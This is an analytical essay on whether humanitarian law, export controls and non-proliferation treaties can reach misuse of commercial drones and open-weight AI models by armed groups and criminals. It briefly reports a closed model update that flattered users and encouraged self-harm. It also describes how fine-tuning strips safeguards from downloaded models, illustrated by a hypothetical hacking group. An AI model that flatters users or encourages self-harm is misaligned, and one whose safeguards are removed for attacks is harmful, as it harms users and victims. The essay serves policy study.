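# How rules made for states handle AI misuse by groups and individuals

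## What state-based regimes assume, and what diffuse misuse is

Governments limit the spread and use of dangerous weapons mainly through three bodies of international rules: humanitarian law, export controls and non-proliferation treaties. Each is a state-based regime, meaning that states agreed on the rules, bear most of the duties, and carry them out through national laws and officials. The negotiators were thinking of armies, arsenals and arms factories, mostly those of other states.

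Two technologies fit that picture badly. Small drones sold in ordinary shops can scout for an armed group or carry its bombs, and artificial intelligence (AI) models that anyone can download can help a criminal attack a computer network. Both give non-state actors, meaning people or groups who do not act under the lawful authority of any state, abilities that once required a government's budget. Diffuse misuse occurs when many such people or groups separately use a widely available technology to cause harm, with no single supplier or state behind them. If ten thousand strangers have the same file and a few dozen of them intend harm, the police cannot stop them by arresting one supplier, as they could with a dealer who ships rifles to a militia.

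### What the three families of rules forbid

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, limits how people fight. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sets out its core in *What Is International Humanitarian Law?*. Fighters may direct attacks only at military targets, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive against the military advantage they expect, and must take constant care to spare civilians. Other rules protect prisoners and the wounded, and separate treaties ban particular weapons, such as anti-personnel mines. The law binds rebel groups as well as governments once they are parties to an armed conflict, which makes it the least state-bound of the three families. But it applies, with small exceptions, only during armed conflict, and a clash with an armed group counts as one only if the violence is intense enough and the group organised enough. Riots and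 sporadic attacks fall outside it. States are mainly responsible for passing laws and punishing war crimes. In *Addressing Modern-Day Armed Conflicts*, Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, writes that the drafters of the Geneva Conventions and their 1977 Protocols mostly had wars between states in mind, although most of today's conflicts involve armed groups. She still defends the law as fit for today's conflicts.

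An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending a listed item, or an item for a listed use or user, abroad. The offence is exporting without a licence, and owning the item at home may be lawful. Many of the lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states by the World Trade Organization's count. Its members agree by consensus which munitions and dual-use items to control. A dual-use item is a good, program or piece of know-how with both civilian and military uses, such as a precision machine tool. The members' decisions bind them politically but not legally, so a list takes legal effect in a country only after its government has written it into national law, which exporting companies and individuals must obey.

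Each non-proliferation treaty covers a whole class of weapon. In the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the five nuclear-armed members promised not to transfer such weapons to anyone, the other members promised not to acquire them, and international inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 go further and forbid all members to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons. Only states join these treaties, so the treaties apply to private people only indirectly, through the criminal law of whichever state those people are in. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025), the Global Challenges Foundation finds that frameworks that depend on national implementation and slow diplomacy are poorly suited to fast, decentralised innovation.

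### Four shared assumptions

Paddy Ginn, writing in 2026 for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, argues that the agreements on conventional arms rest on a picture of weapons as recognisable, durable objects that move along military supply chains. That picture contains two assumptions, and the wider body of rules adds two more:

- The dangerous thing is an identifiable object.
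- Officials can observe its transfer, at a factory gate, a port or a border.
- Some state answers for whoever holds it.
- Few suppliers exist, so that a rule on suppliers catches most of the supply.

The three families depend on these assumptions to different degrees. Humanitarian law can do without most of them, since a fighter who murders a prisoner with a kitchen knife still commits a war crime, but it does need a party organised enough to obey and a state or court able to punish. Export controls need all four. Nuclear non-proliferation has worked under unusually favourable conditions, because the material is scarce, detectable and expensive to make.

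The AK-47 fits the assumptions of state-based regimes because, although it has been made in very large numbers, there are fairly few governments to negotiate with over its production. The name strictly means one early Soviet model, but people use it for the whole Kalashnikov family of rifles. Jenzen-Jones, in *Global Development and Production of Self-loading Service Rifles*, estimates that factories have made at least 76 million of them, over 40 per cent of all self-loading military rifles. They spread through Soviet programmes that shared production with allies and client states, partly to keep those states dependent. The large makers of military small arms are often wholly or partly state-controlled. According to Small Arms Survey's *Military Assault Rifles* (2013), more than 13 states have produced near-identical versions.

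Rifles can also be identified individually. The United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* (2005) commits states to require a unique mark on every small arm at manufacture, giving the maker, the country and a serial number. The mark should go on a part whose loss would permanently disable the weapon, such as the receiver, which houses the firing mechanism. States undertake to keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and import and export records for at least 20. A government that seizes a rifle can then ask another government where the rifle went after it left the factory.

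Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) shows the method in use. The organisation's investigators spent three years behind the front lines in Iraq and Syria and analysed more than 40,000 items that had belonged to Islamic State forces. One was an AKM, the modernised Kalashnikov, found in Mosul in November 2016. Investigators established that Romania had exported it on 16 November 2002 to a company in the United States, as part of an order for 22,000 rifles of which 12,000 were delivered. They could trace it no further because the company did not answer their questions.

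A second find, an anti-tank missile tube, moved much faster. Bulgaria exported it to the US Army on 12 December 2015 under an end-user certificate naming the United States. Iraqi police took it from Islamic State fighters in Ramadi no more than 59 days later. The certificate did not stop the diversion, but it meant that a government had made a commitment and could be asked to explain.

These assumptions hold imperfectly even for rifles. Investigators found weapons with their factory marks painted over or ground away. Jenzen-Jones cites an estimate that about half of the Kalashnikovs made by 2009 were unlicensed, but "unlicensed" means that the maker lacked rights to the design, so an unlicensed rifle may still have come from a state factory with a serial number.

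### Open weights and shop-bought hardware

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests. These models are called closed. An open-weight model has published weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer this term to "open source" because many developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years.

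Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated a closed model, GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Later that year it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which users were soon downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If that model had the same fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone switch to it. Hosting sites can delete a model, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by over 100 experts, such removals deter many casual wrongdoers. Motivated ones can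 find a copy elsewhere or keep their own.

The developer also cannot see what people do with a downloaded model, because it runs on the user's own machine. Requests to a closed model pass through the company's servers, where staff can check who the customer is, look for signs of abuse and close the account. Safeguards are the measures that make a model or its provider refuse or block harmful requests, and the developer cannot keep them in place on a downloaded model. Some are separate filters, which the user can switch off. Others come from training, and a user can gradually remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo the safeguards of any model, and that the practical aim is to make this laborious.

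Legal terms do little to fill the gap. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. They add that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release, and so encourages developers of open models to take precautions beforehand.

The freedom that lets users defeat safeguards is also why people want open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists benefits that depend on it: speakers of minority languages can adapt a model that its developer would never have adapted for them, users can keep sensitive records on their own machines, and outside researchers can look for flaws. Export controls have long covered dual-use goods, but an official reviewing a machine tool export can ask who is buying it and why. Once weights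 are public, people can get them without applying, so officials have no chance to ask.

Drone parts raise a similar difficulty. Commodity hardware is equipment sold in ordinary consumer or business markets, such as hobby drones and gaming graphics cards. The drones that have changed insurgents' tactics cost under 1,000 US dollars, according to Kozlowskyj's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups* (2025). A gaming card can run the smaller open-weight models, but the largest need far more expensive machines, owned or rented. As Ginn observes, a group can lawfully buy motors, batteries, processors and flight controllers from different sellers and assemble them into a military capability. It can also replace each part separately, so a drone has no equivalent of the rifle's receiver. Ginn thinks investigators could still trace drones if states combined serial numbers with firmware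 records, purchase histories and communications data.

Bulk buying also leaves traces. Islamic State bought bomb-making chemicals in quantities that Conflict Armament Research thought likely to stand out in sellers' records. A group that needs forty drones is harder to spot among millions of hobbyists, and a group that needs only one download is even harder to detect.

The assumption that there are few suppliers holds up better than the other three, at least at the development stage. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can make one. Once the weights are public, however, anyone with a copy can supply the model to others at almost no cost. One of the main disputes in the field is whether rules can still be effective if they apply to developers before the weights are published.

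### Two cases

*Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), announced a project on how non-state actors might get hold of AI. It criticized policy debate for reducing the subject to the diversion of autonomous weapons. The project uses two case studies, converted commercial drones and the malicious use of open language models, because they depend on different mixes of computing power, data, skill and money. The hypothetical cases below follow the same division.

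In the drone case, an armed group fighting its own government buys hobby drones from ordinary retailers and fits them with freely available target-recognition software. No foreign state sponsors the group. The manufacturer sold drones made to carry cameras, and the programmers published a tool that farmers and rescue teams also use. The harm begins with how the group uses the drones and software together.

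A clear example of diffuse misuse is a criminal group that downloads an open-weight model, strips its safeguards and uses it to break into company networks for money. The group's members live in several countries and its victims in others, and the developer has never heard of any of them. There is no war and no weapon in the usual sense, and only data crosses borders.

Whether a rule reaches either group depends on whom it binds, what act or item it covers, and who can enforce it. The certificate for the Bulgarian missile bound the United States government and covered what the buyer did with the missile. Bulgaria could enforce it by weighing the breach when the next American order came in, as the European Union's common rules on arms exports call for. The drone group and the hackers signed nothing, and no exporting government will review future orders from them.

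There are five competing views on how to handle AI misuse by groups and individuals. Some people argue that the law of war already covers armed groups but lacks enforcement. Others would extend non-proliferation treaties to private actors by requiring every state to outlaw and prevent private acquisition of the most dangerous capabilities. Supporters of export controls would aim them at a chokepoint, a step that a capability must pass through and that few enough parties control for a rule to work. A fourth group would put legal duties on companies that publish models, host files or sell drones. A fifth argues that nobody can deny access for long, and that governments should build resilience, the capacity of a society to prevent, absorb and repair harm once a capability is widely available.

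## The view that the law of war already covers armed groups

Many humanitarian lawyers, including the ICRC's, think the law of war already binds armed groups and that the problem is poor compliance. In its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC calls the existing principles "technology neutral". They apply whatever weapons people use, so a rebel commander who deliberately sends an armed drone into a crowded market commits the same crime as one who shells it. On this view, governments would gain more from training fighters, talking to armed groups and trying war criminals than from writing a new treaty for each invention. The ICRC makes an exception for autonomous weapons, for which it also wants a new treaty.

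### How the rules bind groups that never signed them

The basic rule for civil wars is Common Article 3, so named because it appears in identical words in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949. It applies to armed conflicts that are not between states, and it binds "each Party to the conflict", including rebels. Each side must treat humanely anyone who is not fighting or has stopped, such as a prisoner or a wounded soldier. Murder, torture, hostage-taking and sentencing without a proper court are unlawful. Governments feared that applying the article would amount to recognising rebels as a lawful authority, so the drafters added a sentence saying that it does not.

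Additional Protocol II of 1977 goes further, forbidding both sides to attack civilians or commit violence meant mainly to terrorise them. But it covers fewer wars, because the government must be one of the sides, and the group must have a responsible command and hold enough territory to keep up military operations and carry out the Protocol. Many groups hold no territory, and some states with long experience of insurgency, including Iraq, Syria and Turkey, have not joined.

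Customary law fills much of the gap. Its rules bind because states generally follow them and accept them as law, whether or not a given state has signed a treaty. A 2005 ICRC study concluded that the main rules on attacks also apply as custom in civil wars. These rules are distinction between military and civilian targets, precaution, and proportionality, which bans excessive civilian harm. Custom matters most for proportionality, because neither Common Article 3 nor Additional Protocol II includes it.

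Lawyers disagree about why the law of war binds armed groups that never agreed to it. The usual answer is that when a state ratifies a treaty, it makes law for everyone on its territory, just as its parliament does. Rebels who deny the state's authority tend to find this unconvincing. Other lawyers therefore base the duty on customary law, or on the group's own claim to govern people and land.

All these rules apply only if there is an armed conflict, and the Conventions don't define that term. In its opinion paper *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law*, the ICRC argues that the omission was deliberate. An armed conflict exists as a matter of fact, whether or not anyone declares or recognises it, so a government cannot escape the law by calling rebels bandits.

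The UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later supplied a test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb tried for crimes committed against Muslims in north-western Bosnia in 1992. In 1995 its appeal judges held that a civil war exists where there is "protracted armed violence between governmental authorities and organized armed groups", or between such groups. In 1997 the trial judges drew two requirements from this definition, the intensity of the conflict and the organisation of the parties.

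Later cases, above all the 2008 judgment on the Kosovo commander Ramush Haradinaj, listed signs that judges should look for:

- **Intensity:** the number and length of clashes, the weapons and quantity of munitions, the number and type of forces taking part, the casualties and destruction, and how many civilians fled.
- **Organisation:** a command structure with disciplinary rules, a headquarters, control of territory, access to weapons and recruits, the ability to plan and coordinate operations, and the ability to speak with one voice, for instance to agree a ceasefire.

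No single sign is essential. The Haradinaj judges also read "protracted" as being more about intensity than duration, so a short but violent campaign can qualify as an armed conflict.

Cheap drones make it easier for a group to reach the required intensity without the required organisation. A few dozen people with drones can inflict casualties that once took a battalion, and can force a government to send in its army, which raises the intensity. But drones do not create a chain of command, and they make it easier to fight without one. A loose network could therefore do the damage of a small war and still fail the organisation test.

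Once the law applies, it covers drones without adjustment. The ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions* treats an armed drone as legally comparable to a helicopter, and its operator as no different from a pilot. The ICRC is more worried about first-person-view (FPV) drones, small machines that a person steers through a front-facing camera, often to crash an explosive into the target. Their cheap analogue cameras can make it hard to tell a fighter from a farmer, or to see how many bystanders are near. Drones that miss may be left on the ground as unexploded bombs. These problems do not make the weapon illegal, but an operator who cannot see well enough to judge the target will often have a duty not to strike.

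The 1995 Tadić ruling established that individuals can be tried for serious violations of Common Article 3, although the article itself contains no penalties. The International Criminal Court (ICC) has since convicted several members of armed groups, including the Congolese rebel commander Bosco Ntaganda, sentenced to 30 years in 2019, and Dominic Ongwen of Uganda's Lord's Resistance Army, sentenced to 25 years in 2021. Commanders can also be guilty if they should have known of their fighters' crimes and did not prevent or punish them.

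The ICC's statute has a gap that matters for drones. It makes intentionally attacking civilians a war crime in any armed conflict, but lists launching a clearly excessive attack as a war crime only in wars between states. A rebel who aims at two soldiers in a full bus station may therefore escape that charge at the ICC, though national prosecutors could still bring other charges.

### Where the reach ends

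The ICRC (2024) estimated that the world had more than 450 armed groups of humanitarian concern, of which more than 130 were parties to an armed conflict and so bound by humanitarian law. The figures come from a survey of its own field offices, which it describes as an operational assessment and not a scientific study. By this rough count, about seven in ten of the groups fall outside the law of war. The UN (2025) used a separate category, "other situations of violence", for deaths in 2024 from unrest, clashes over land and water, and crime in Cameroon, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Sudan. National criminal law and human rights law govern such situations, and the duties in human rights law fall mainly on governments.

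Humanitarian lawyers have a good reason for not simply lowering the threshold at which the law of war applies to armed groups. The law of war lets each side kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. Under human rights law, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), officials may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. If every violent gang counted as a party to a war, police could shoot its members on sight, and the people around them would also be exposed to the looser rules on force.

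Humanitarian law also barely regulates how a group gets its weapons. Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to outlaw private acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but rebels who buy a hundred camera drones break no rule of humanitarian law until they misuse them.

The weapons review is the closest thing to a check before use. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on wars between states, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC holds that a state must repeat the review after any modification that alters the weapon's function or effects, including a change produced by machine learning. Reviewers must be able to predict what the weapon will do, which is difficult for a system that keeps learning.

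Article 36's duty to review new weapons binds only states, and Additional Protocol II has no counterpart to it. The duty also varies among states. According to a UN transcript, Turkey said at the September 2026 UN talks on autonomous weapons that it would conduct reviews only as far as its own obligations went, since it has not joined Additional Protocol I. Some non-members, including the United States, review weapons as a matter of national policy. An armed group that adds new software to a drone makes a change that would oblige many armies to review the weapon, but the group has no such obligation.

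### When a state answers for a group

If the group is hard to hold accountable, its victims may try to hold a government responsible instead. International law offers two narrow ways to do this.

A state is responsible for a group's acts as if they were its own when it directs them closely enough. The leading case is Nicaragua's suit against the United States, which had financed, trained, equipped and organised the contra rebels and helped them choose targets. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that this support did not make the United States responsible for the contras' crimes, because that would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the crimes took place. The Court did hold the United States responsible for its own conduct, including the arming and training, which it found unlawful.

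In 1999 the Yugoslavia tribunal proposed a looser test that would make a state responsible for the acts of an organised group under its "overall control". The International Court of Justice kept the effective control test in 2007, when it considered whether Serbia had committed genocide at Srebrenica through the Bosnian Serb army. It found that Serbia had not, but that it had broken its separate duty to try to prevent the genocide. So a foreign government that gives a militia drones and an instruction manual is unlikely to be responsible for each strike, even if it broke other rules by supplying them.

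The other route is due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to other states from its territory. It goes back to the Corfu Channel case of 1949. Two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but it found that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships.

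This duty suits diffuse misuse better than the effective control test does, because the victim does not have to show who was behind the harm. But a state breaches it only if it knew or should have known, and had the means to act. In 2005 the Court rejected Uganda's complaint that Zaire had tolerated anti-Ugandan rebels on its soil, since the rebels operated in remote mountains that Zaire barely governed. Armed groups often settle in such places because the state is weak there.

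### The talks on autonomous weapons

For more than ten years governments have discussed weapons that pick their own targets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, the risk of acquisition by terrorist groups and the risk of proliferation "should be considered" when such weapons are developed or acquired. The principle is not binding, and a government can satisfy it by considering these risks without acting on them.

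The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) then spent three years on a fuller text. The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), stated that humanitarian law places duties on "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". Rebel groups can be parties to armed conflict, so the draft covered them, but by restating duties they already had. Two other clauses would have worked through governments. One would have committed states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The other would have required states to prevent and suppress violations by people, or on territory, under their jurisdiction.

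The chair removed the clause on manufacture and transfer on 3 September 2026, according to the transcript of the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and he thought "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia said it would have welcomed text on the diversion of such weapons. Even with the clause, a state could have given a militia any weapon capable of lawful use, and no weapon is transferred when a group assembles its own drone.

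The experts adopted the rest by consensus the next day. In November the treaty's review conference had to decide what to do with it. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of one or open to it. The conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and left open whether it will be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted it.

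The spread of autonomous weapons to non-state actors has been a minor topic throughout the discussion. The UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, mentions it as one concern in the preamble, but none of the four operative paragraphs deals with it.

The refusal of a mandate had more to do with military rivalry than with armed groups. At a preparatory meeting for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia repeated its position that humanitarian law already applies in full and that nobody has made a convincing case for further limits. The ICRC starts from a similar premise but draws the opposite conclusion, because states disagree about what the existing rules require of a weapon whose user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it expects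 armed groups, criminals and terrorists to acquire or modify them.

Governments could write a binding protocol that covers armed groups. The 1996 protocol on mines binds every party to a civil war in a member state. It also forbids members to transfer mines to anyone except a state or an authorised state agency. Similar clauses for autonomous weapons would limit leaks from arsenals but do less about weapons that people build from civilian parts. The ICRC points out that the most successful bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, came before anyone had fielded the weapon. Camera drones are already on sale, and target-recognition software is on sale or free to download.

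### Why would an armed group obey?

Sceptics' more basic complaint is that states wrote these rules and armed groups have less reason to follow them. A few national liberation movements attended the conference that produced the 1977 Protocols, but they had no vote, and most of today's groups did not yet exist. A soldier captured in a war between states cannot be tried merely for fighting, whereas a captured rebel can go to prison for rebellion or murder even after carefully sparing civilians. Additional Protocol II only encourages governments to grant a broad amnesty when the fighting ends. Rebels therefore cannot count on better treatment by the enemy, which is the usual reward for keeping the rules, and a weak group may see an advantage in hiding among civilians or frightening them.

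Defenders of the law point to experience with armed groups. The ICRC observes in *Championing IHL compliance in contemporary armed conflict* (2024) that armed groups also write the law into their own codes and disciplinary systems, and it calls dialogue with them indispensable. Because armed groups cannot join treaties, Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation founded in 2000, asks them to sign a "Deed of Commitment" instead. Around fifty have signed its deed renouncing anti-personnel mines, under which they accept outside monitoring. In Sudan, the main southern rebel movement signed in 2001. The government then had less reason to fear that the rebels would keep laying mines, and it ratified the treaty banning them in 2003.

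Armed groups have practical motives for following the rules, since they want the support of local people, recognition abroad and control over their own fighters. In *Compliant Rebels* (2015), the political scientist Hyeran Jo found that rebels who sought legitimacy at home or abroad tended to respect the rules more than those who did not.

That evidence supports the case for dialogue, but it reveals little about the groups that worry governments most. The groups that sign are probably those already inclined to comply, whereas Islamic State filmed its murders to attract recruits. A deed also works only if fighters follow their leaders' orders. A movement with a central command could renounce self-targeting drones much as others renounced mines, but scattered cells that share instructions online have nobody who could sign for them all.

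Governments break the law of war too. The UN recorded more than 120 armed conflicts in 2024 and condemned both blatant violations of the law and permissive readings of it, criticism that applies to governments as well. If armies complied better, armed groups would lose one of their excuses for breaking the law.

### The law applied to the two cases

In the drone case, if the group has a dozen members and has struck a police station twice, the violence is sporadic and the group is loosely organised. The attackers are ordinary criminals, and the law of war does not apply. If instead several hundred fighters under one command have attacked for months and the government has deployed its army, an armed conflict exists, and Common Article 3 and customary law bind the group. Additional Protocol II also applies if the group holds territory and the country has joined the protocol.

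The group may have added target recognition because jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone. The UN Secretary-General's *Current developments in science and technology* (2025) identifies this interference as a cause of the growing use of AI in drones. What the software does matters legally. If a pilot picks out a truck and the drone merely locks on to it, the ICRC does not count the drone as an autonomous weapon. If the drone searches an area and chooses among whatever looks like a truck, the ICRC does. The experts' agreed description gives the same result for a home-made weapon, because the chair recorded in the UN transcript that it depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for.

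Before launching the searching version, a commander must judge whether every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area it covers and at any point in its flight. That may be possible over a front line with no civilians. But a program that recognises pickup trucks cannot tell whose they are, so launching it over a road that farmers also use would very likely breach the rules on distinction and precaution. A prosecutor would still have to find the person who launched it and prove what that person knew.

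The shop that sold the drones and the programmer who published the software are not parties to the conflict. The ICC could convict them as accomplices only if it found that they helped for the purpose of facilitating the crime. The law of war can therefore be used to punish the attack on the road, but it would not have prevented the purchase, download or assembly.

The law of war does not apply in the model case. The hackers are not fighting anyone, and breaking into a company for money is an ordinary crime even if the company's country is at war, unless the attack is connected with that war. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime commits its members to outlaw hacking and help one another investigate it. If a state knew that the hackers were working from its territory and did nothing, the victims' governments could invoke due diligence.

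How far that duty extends to computer networks is unsettled. In 2015 a UN expert group recommended, as a voluntary norm, that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts carried out by computer. Digital Watch, a digital-policy observatory, reported that near the end of a later five-year round of UN talks, the European Union, Switzerland and Canada were among those disappointed by how little of the discussion on state responsibility and due diligence had reached the draft text. The hackers in this case are spread over several countries, and each government may know of one member or none.

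## The view that non-proliferation treaties can be extended to private actors

Members of non-proliferation treaties promise not to make, hold or hand over a weapon at all, so these treaties apply earlier than the law of war, which judges how fighters use it. People who want to extend the treaties to AI point out that governments have already extended them once to private groups, through Security Council Resolution 1540 on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Supporters want a similar rule for AI abilities that could do comparable harm, backed by a count of the specialised chips that the strongest models depend on.

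### How the three treaties work

Nearly every state belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty's five nuclear-armed members promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes terrorist groups as well as governments. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they keep a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate on disarmament.

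Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitor treaty members without nuclear weapons. Each government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare the results with the records, and leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. They aim to detect quickly the removal of roughly enough material for a first bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These checks can miss sites that a government doesn't declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret programme alongside its declared one. The agency then wrote an Additional Protocol, which gives it wider access in the states that accept it.

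Chemical weapons are harder to define, since many poisons are also industrial ingredients. Under the 1993 convention, a toxic chemical therefore counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted use, such as medicine or manufacturing, and has a quantity that fits that use. Members must declare plants that handle more than set amounts of listed chemicals and open them to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Any member may demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though none has done so. Each member must also make it a crime for anyone on its territory, and for its citizens abroad, to break the ban.

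The biological convention likewise obliges members to prohibit and prevent these weapons on their territory, but it has no inspectors. Its negotiators thought in 1972 that germ weapons had little military value, and the Soviet Union resisted inspection on its soil. Inspectors would also have no fixed quantity to audit, because a laboratory that grows germs for a weapon can look like one that grows them for vaccines, and a few cells can become a large stock in days. The Soviet Union later ran an enormous secret programme in breach of the treaty. In 1995 governments began negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and of its own defensive research. A working group that members set up in 2022 has reopened the question of inspections.

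### Aum Shinrikyo, the Khan network and Resolution 1540

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose leader preached a coming apocalypse, showed that a private group could make a chemical weapon. It had around 10,000 members in Japan, including trained chemists, and a great deal of money. It bought ingredients through front companies and built a plant near Mount Fuji to produce about 70 tonnes of the nerve agent sarin. The plant never worked properly, so the chemists made small batches instead. Members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 they punctured bags of impure sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

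Japanese police had found chemical traces of sarin near Aum Shinrikyo's buildings months before the sect's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, but making sarin was not yet a crime in Japan. The government had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which did not come into force until 1997. Parliament made producing sarin a crime within weeks of the attack.

Criminal law had less to do with the failure of Aum's other projects. Japan had outlawed biological weapons in 1982, and the sect tried to make them anyway. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop, but it was a strain used in animal vaccines and harmed nobody. The sect also bought a sheep station in Western Australia, partly to look for uranium, but never came close to building a bomb.

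Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who built up Pakistan's uranium enrichment, exposed a different gap. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch engineering firm and took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that concentrate the form of uranium that bombs need. From the late 1980s his network sold designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A businessman in Dubai handled orders, and a factory in Malaysia made parts that its managers said they believed were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003 American and British intelligence officers tracked a ship carrying those parts towards Libya, and it was diverted to an Italian port. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

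Khan's customers were governments, but many of his suppliers were private firms in countries that had broken no treaty. Pakistan had not joined the nuclear treaty, and Malaysia had no law that required the factory to seek a licence. How much Pakistani officials knew is still in dispute.

The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every UN member, including those that had stayed out of the non-proliferation treaties. Governments must not support non-state actors who try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid private people to do these things, attempt them, or help or finance them. They must also account for and guard related materials, police their borders and license exports.

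UN Security Council Resolution 1540 defines means of delivery narrowly, as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and "are specially designed for such use". A camera drone does not meet that definition. If a group fitted one with a tank of sarin, lawyers could argue about whether the change made it specially designed, but the sarin would be illegal in any case. The resolution does not cover a drone that drops an ordinary grenade.

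India and other governments objected at the time that fifteen Council members were writing laws for the whole world. The Council has kept the resolution in force anyway, and in 2022 it extended the supervising committee's mandate to 2032. By then about 185 of the 193 UN members had sent the committee at least one report on their laws. The number of reports overstates compliance, because the committee's reviews have found that legal bans are more common than working controls over materials, and that controls on biological materials are particularly weak. The committee cannot punish a government that does nothing, so it relies on reminders and on matching states that want help with states that offer it. Some governments did fill gaps, as Malaysia did with an export control law in 2010.

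Attacks have been rare, but it is hard to tell how much the resolution has contributed, since few groups have tried to make such weapons and those that did found it difficult. A ban is weakest where a group has taken territory from the state that should enforce it. UN and OPCW investigators found that Islamic State used mustard agent in Syria in 2015 and 2016, although Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013.

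### The case for doing the same with AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that AI belongs with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and that comparisons with electricity or the printing press miss its danger. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect the threat of sabotage to restrain great powers, because a state that sought AI dominance would risk attacks by rivals on its data centres or training runs. For terrorists and small pariah states, which they call "rogue actors", they would rely instead on denying them the means to misuse AI. They argue that all governments share an interest in this, even while they compete.

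They propose three sets of measures, each with a precedent in weapons control:

- **Compute security** follows the control of fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons. Governments would know where the high-end AI chips are, by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and using chips that can report their location, and would stop smugglers from supplying rogue actors.
- **Information security** follows the protection of other sensitive secrets. Developers would guard the weights of the most advanced models against theft.
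- **AI security** follows the screening of DNA orders for known pathogens. Companies would have incentives to build in safeguards that detect and block malicious use.

They admit that politics is the harder part. They call adding a location feature to a chip a "tame" problem, one with a clear test of success. Enforcing export controls, sharing reports of suspicious shipments and getting countries to coordinate are "wicked" problems, which change as people try to solve them.

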